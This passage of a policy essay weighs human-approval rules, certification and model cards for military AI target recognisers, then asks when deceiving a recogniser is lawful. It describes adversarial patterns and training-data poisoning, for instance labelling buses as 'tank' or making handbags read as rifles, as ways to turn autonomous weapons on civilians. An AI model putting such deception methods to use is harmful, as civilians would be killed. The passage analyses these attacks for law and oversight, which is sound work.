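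This seems the best supported of the arguments for autonomous use, although the Patriot that shot down a British jet shows that how bounded a setting is depends on the traffic in it. The U.S. Department of Defense exempts operator-supervised weapons from the senior review if they defend bases or crewed vehicles against sudden or massed attacks and select only objects such as missiles and vehicles, not people. A further exemption covers supervised weapons that defend uncrewed vehicles in the field. It isn't limited to sudden or massed attacks, so it could apply to a weapon that guards a robot vehicle on a road with civilian trucks. Recognizing targets there is much harder than recognizing a missile over open sea.

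A third group holds that a person must make the decision to kill. About 30 countries and 165 nongovernmental organisations have called for a ban on lethal autonomous weapons, partly because such weapons might malfunction or fail to distinguish civilians. Better recognisers would weaken this practical argument. They also argue on moral grounds that someone has to judge whether a particular death is justified and answer for it, and that no test result can replace that judgement.

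The main practical objection to requiring human approval is that a drone can't ask for it when its link is jammed, so a strict rule would make the drone useless. ARI accepts that this is the strongest military case for autonomy, but points out that nobody can stop a mistake without the link. The US government answers that people can exercise judgement before launch. Whether that is enough depends on how well they can predict what the weapon will find, which is easier for open sea than for a town.

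### A five-second minimum

In April 2026 ARI proposed that Congress require at least five seconds for a human decision before an autonomous lethal attack. Commanders could waive the rule when a mission required it, but would have to notify Congress. Defences that can't tolerate any delay would be exempt. The aim is to make human approval the default, so that armed forces have to justify removing it.

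ARI bases the number on research into how quickly people grasp a situation. People understand very little in less than about three seconds, and their understanding keeps improving until about seven. But one of the two studies ARI cites tested how long drivers need to take in a traffic scene, which is a familiar kind of sight. An operator may have to judge an unfamiliar vehicle in a grainy radar image and then consider who is standing near it.

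The proposal also fits poorly with its main example, the Patriot shootdowns. ARI cites them to argue that an operator can't assess and override a recommendation when an engagement lasts ten seconds or less, yet its proposal guarantees only five seconds. Five seconds for the decision alone may be better than ten that also include detection and flight, but ARI doesn't compare the two. Air defence would probably fall under the exemption for urgent defence, so the rule might not have applied to the Patriot crews.

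One person may also supervise many weapons. If 20 munitions each find a target at the same moment, the operator has five seconds for all of them, or a quarter of a second each, so the law would also have to limit overlapping decisions. Where jamming makes contact impossible, the five-second minimum would prohibit strikes unless a commander waived it. If commanders did so routinely, Congress would get many notifications, but operators would rarely get five seconds to decide.

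ARI itself says that time is necessary but not sufficient, and that operators also need training, clear displays and a command culture that encourages them to question the machine. Automation bias could persist despite a five-second wait, because an operator might simply wait for the button to become active.

### Certification before purchase

ARI's other proposal would require developers to show that a recogniser meets standards of robustness, oversight, verification, explainability and privacy before the Pentagon awards a contract. A document called a model card would list the training data and its gaps, the conditions in which testers validated the system, its known failures, and the uses for which it is not certified.

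This would address some of the failures in military use more directly than a delay would. With a card for the early version of Maven, users could have known that its training images came from Afghanistan before they tried it in Ukraine. A card for the Air Force's missile detector could have ruled out its use at steep viewing angles. Better records would also help with poisoned data. Kwik (2024), in *Is wearing these sunglasses an attack?*, notes that even the Pentagon has used gig workers to label data for drone software, so a buyer may not know who labeled each image.

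However, a card can list only the failures that someone has found. Many contracts pay for systems that don't exist yet, so the final network may not be available for testing before the contract is awarded. The card would also go out of date each time the network was retrained. A detailed list of failures would help an opponent, so the most useful parts would probably be secret, which would limit outside scrutiny. A requirement for explainability could achieve little if developers met it with heat maps that don't help people catch errors.

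Extra certification would also slow purchases, and the June memorandum orders the government to remove "unnecessary barriers to rapid deployment". Delay can also lead to deaths if an older, less accurate weapon stays in use. A reasonable compromise might be for testers to approve a recogniser quickly for one sensor, region and set of targets, then extend the approval as they gather evidence.

### Can deceiving a recogniser be unlawful?

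Most deception in war is legal. Camouflage, decoys, smoke and jamming normally count as ruses, which Additional Protocol I permits. Kwik argues that countermeasures against AI generally count as ruses too. An armed force that uses a recogniser keeps its own duties even when the enemy deceives it, so if it attacks a bus, it can't excuse itself simply by blaming the deception.

The difficult cases are those in which the trick directs fire at civilians. Kwik imagines a force that makes an autonomous system classify handbags as rifles near a busy market, so that it shoots at shoppers instead of the force's own soldiers. Hackers who took over a weapon and aimed it at the market would clearly be attackers, with all the duties that apply to an attacker. When the opponent uses an altered image or object, the weapon stays under its owner's control but attacks what the opponent has made it misread.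 Kwik fears that each side could then call the other the attacker and neither would accept responsibility.

Kwik proposes to decide such cases by whether the harm was foreseeable. This test would distinguish between many of the countermeasures that armed forces use or could use. Stripes on an army truck would most likely just make a drone miss it, so they would remain an ordinary ruse. A dummy launcher draws missiles to wherever it stands, so someone who puts one beside a block of flats instead of in an empty field could easily predict the danger to the residents. Someone who poisons a training set so that buses are labelled "tank" can also predict what the weapon will do.

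Foreseeability is harder to judge when the deceiver knows little about the recogniser. An opponent who designs a pattern against a substitute network may expect it to hide a tank, but can't know whether the real network will lock on to a car behind the tank instead. If only actual knowledge counted, the legal test would favour those who avoided finding out. A standard based on what a reasonable commander should have foreseen would reduce this problem, but courts would have to decide how much a commander should know about neural networks.

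Disguising a tank as a civilian vehicle raises the question of perfidy, which the law forbids. Perfidy includes killing or capturing enemies after leading them to believe that one has legal protection, for example by pretending to be a civilian. Suppose a pattern makes a network classify a tank as a bus, while any person would still see a tank. Using the pattern only to escape is camouflage, but if the crew uses it to get close and then opens fire, lawyers could disagree about whether the crew has betrayed anyone's trust, since no human believed the tank was a bus.

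Gallego argues that adversaries could cause hastily fielded American weapons to kill civilians in an allied country, so that its government restricts or closes US bases. Under Kwik's test, this would be a clear case for treating the deceiver as an attacker, because the deception is intended to cause the harm. That intent could still be hard to prove, because an ordinary misclassification could leave much the same wreckage. Investigators would need the recogniser, its records and the altered object to show that a deliberate pattern caused the error.
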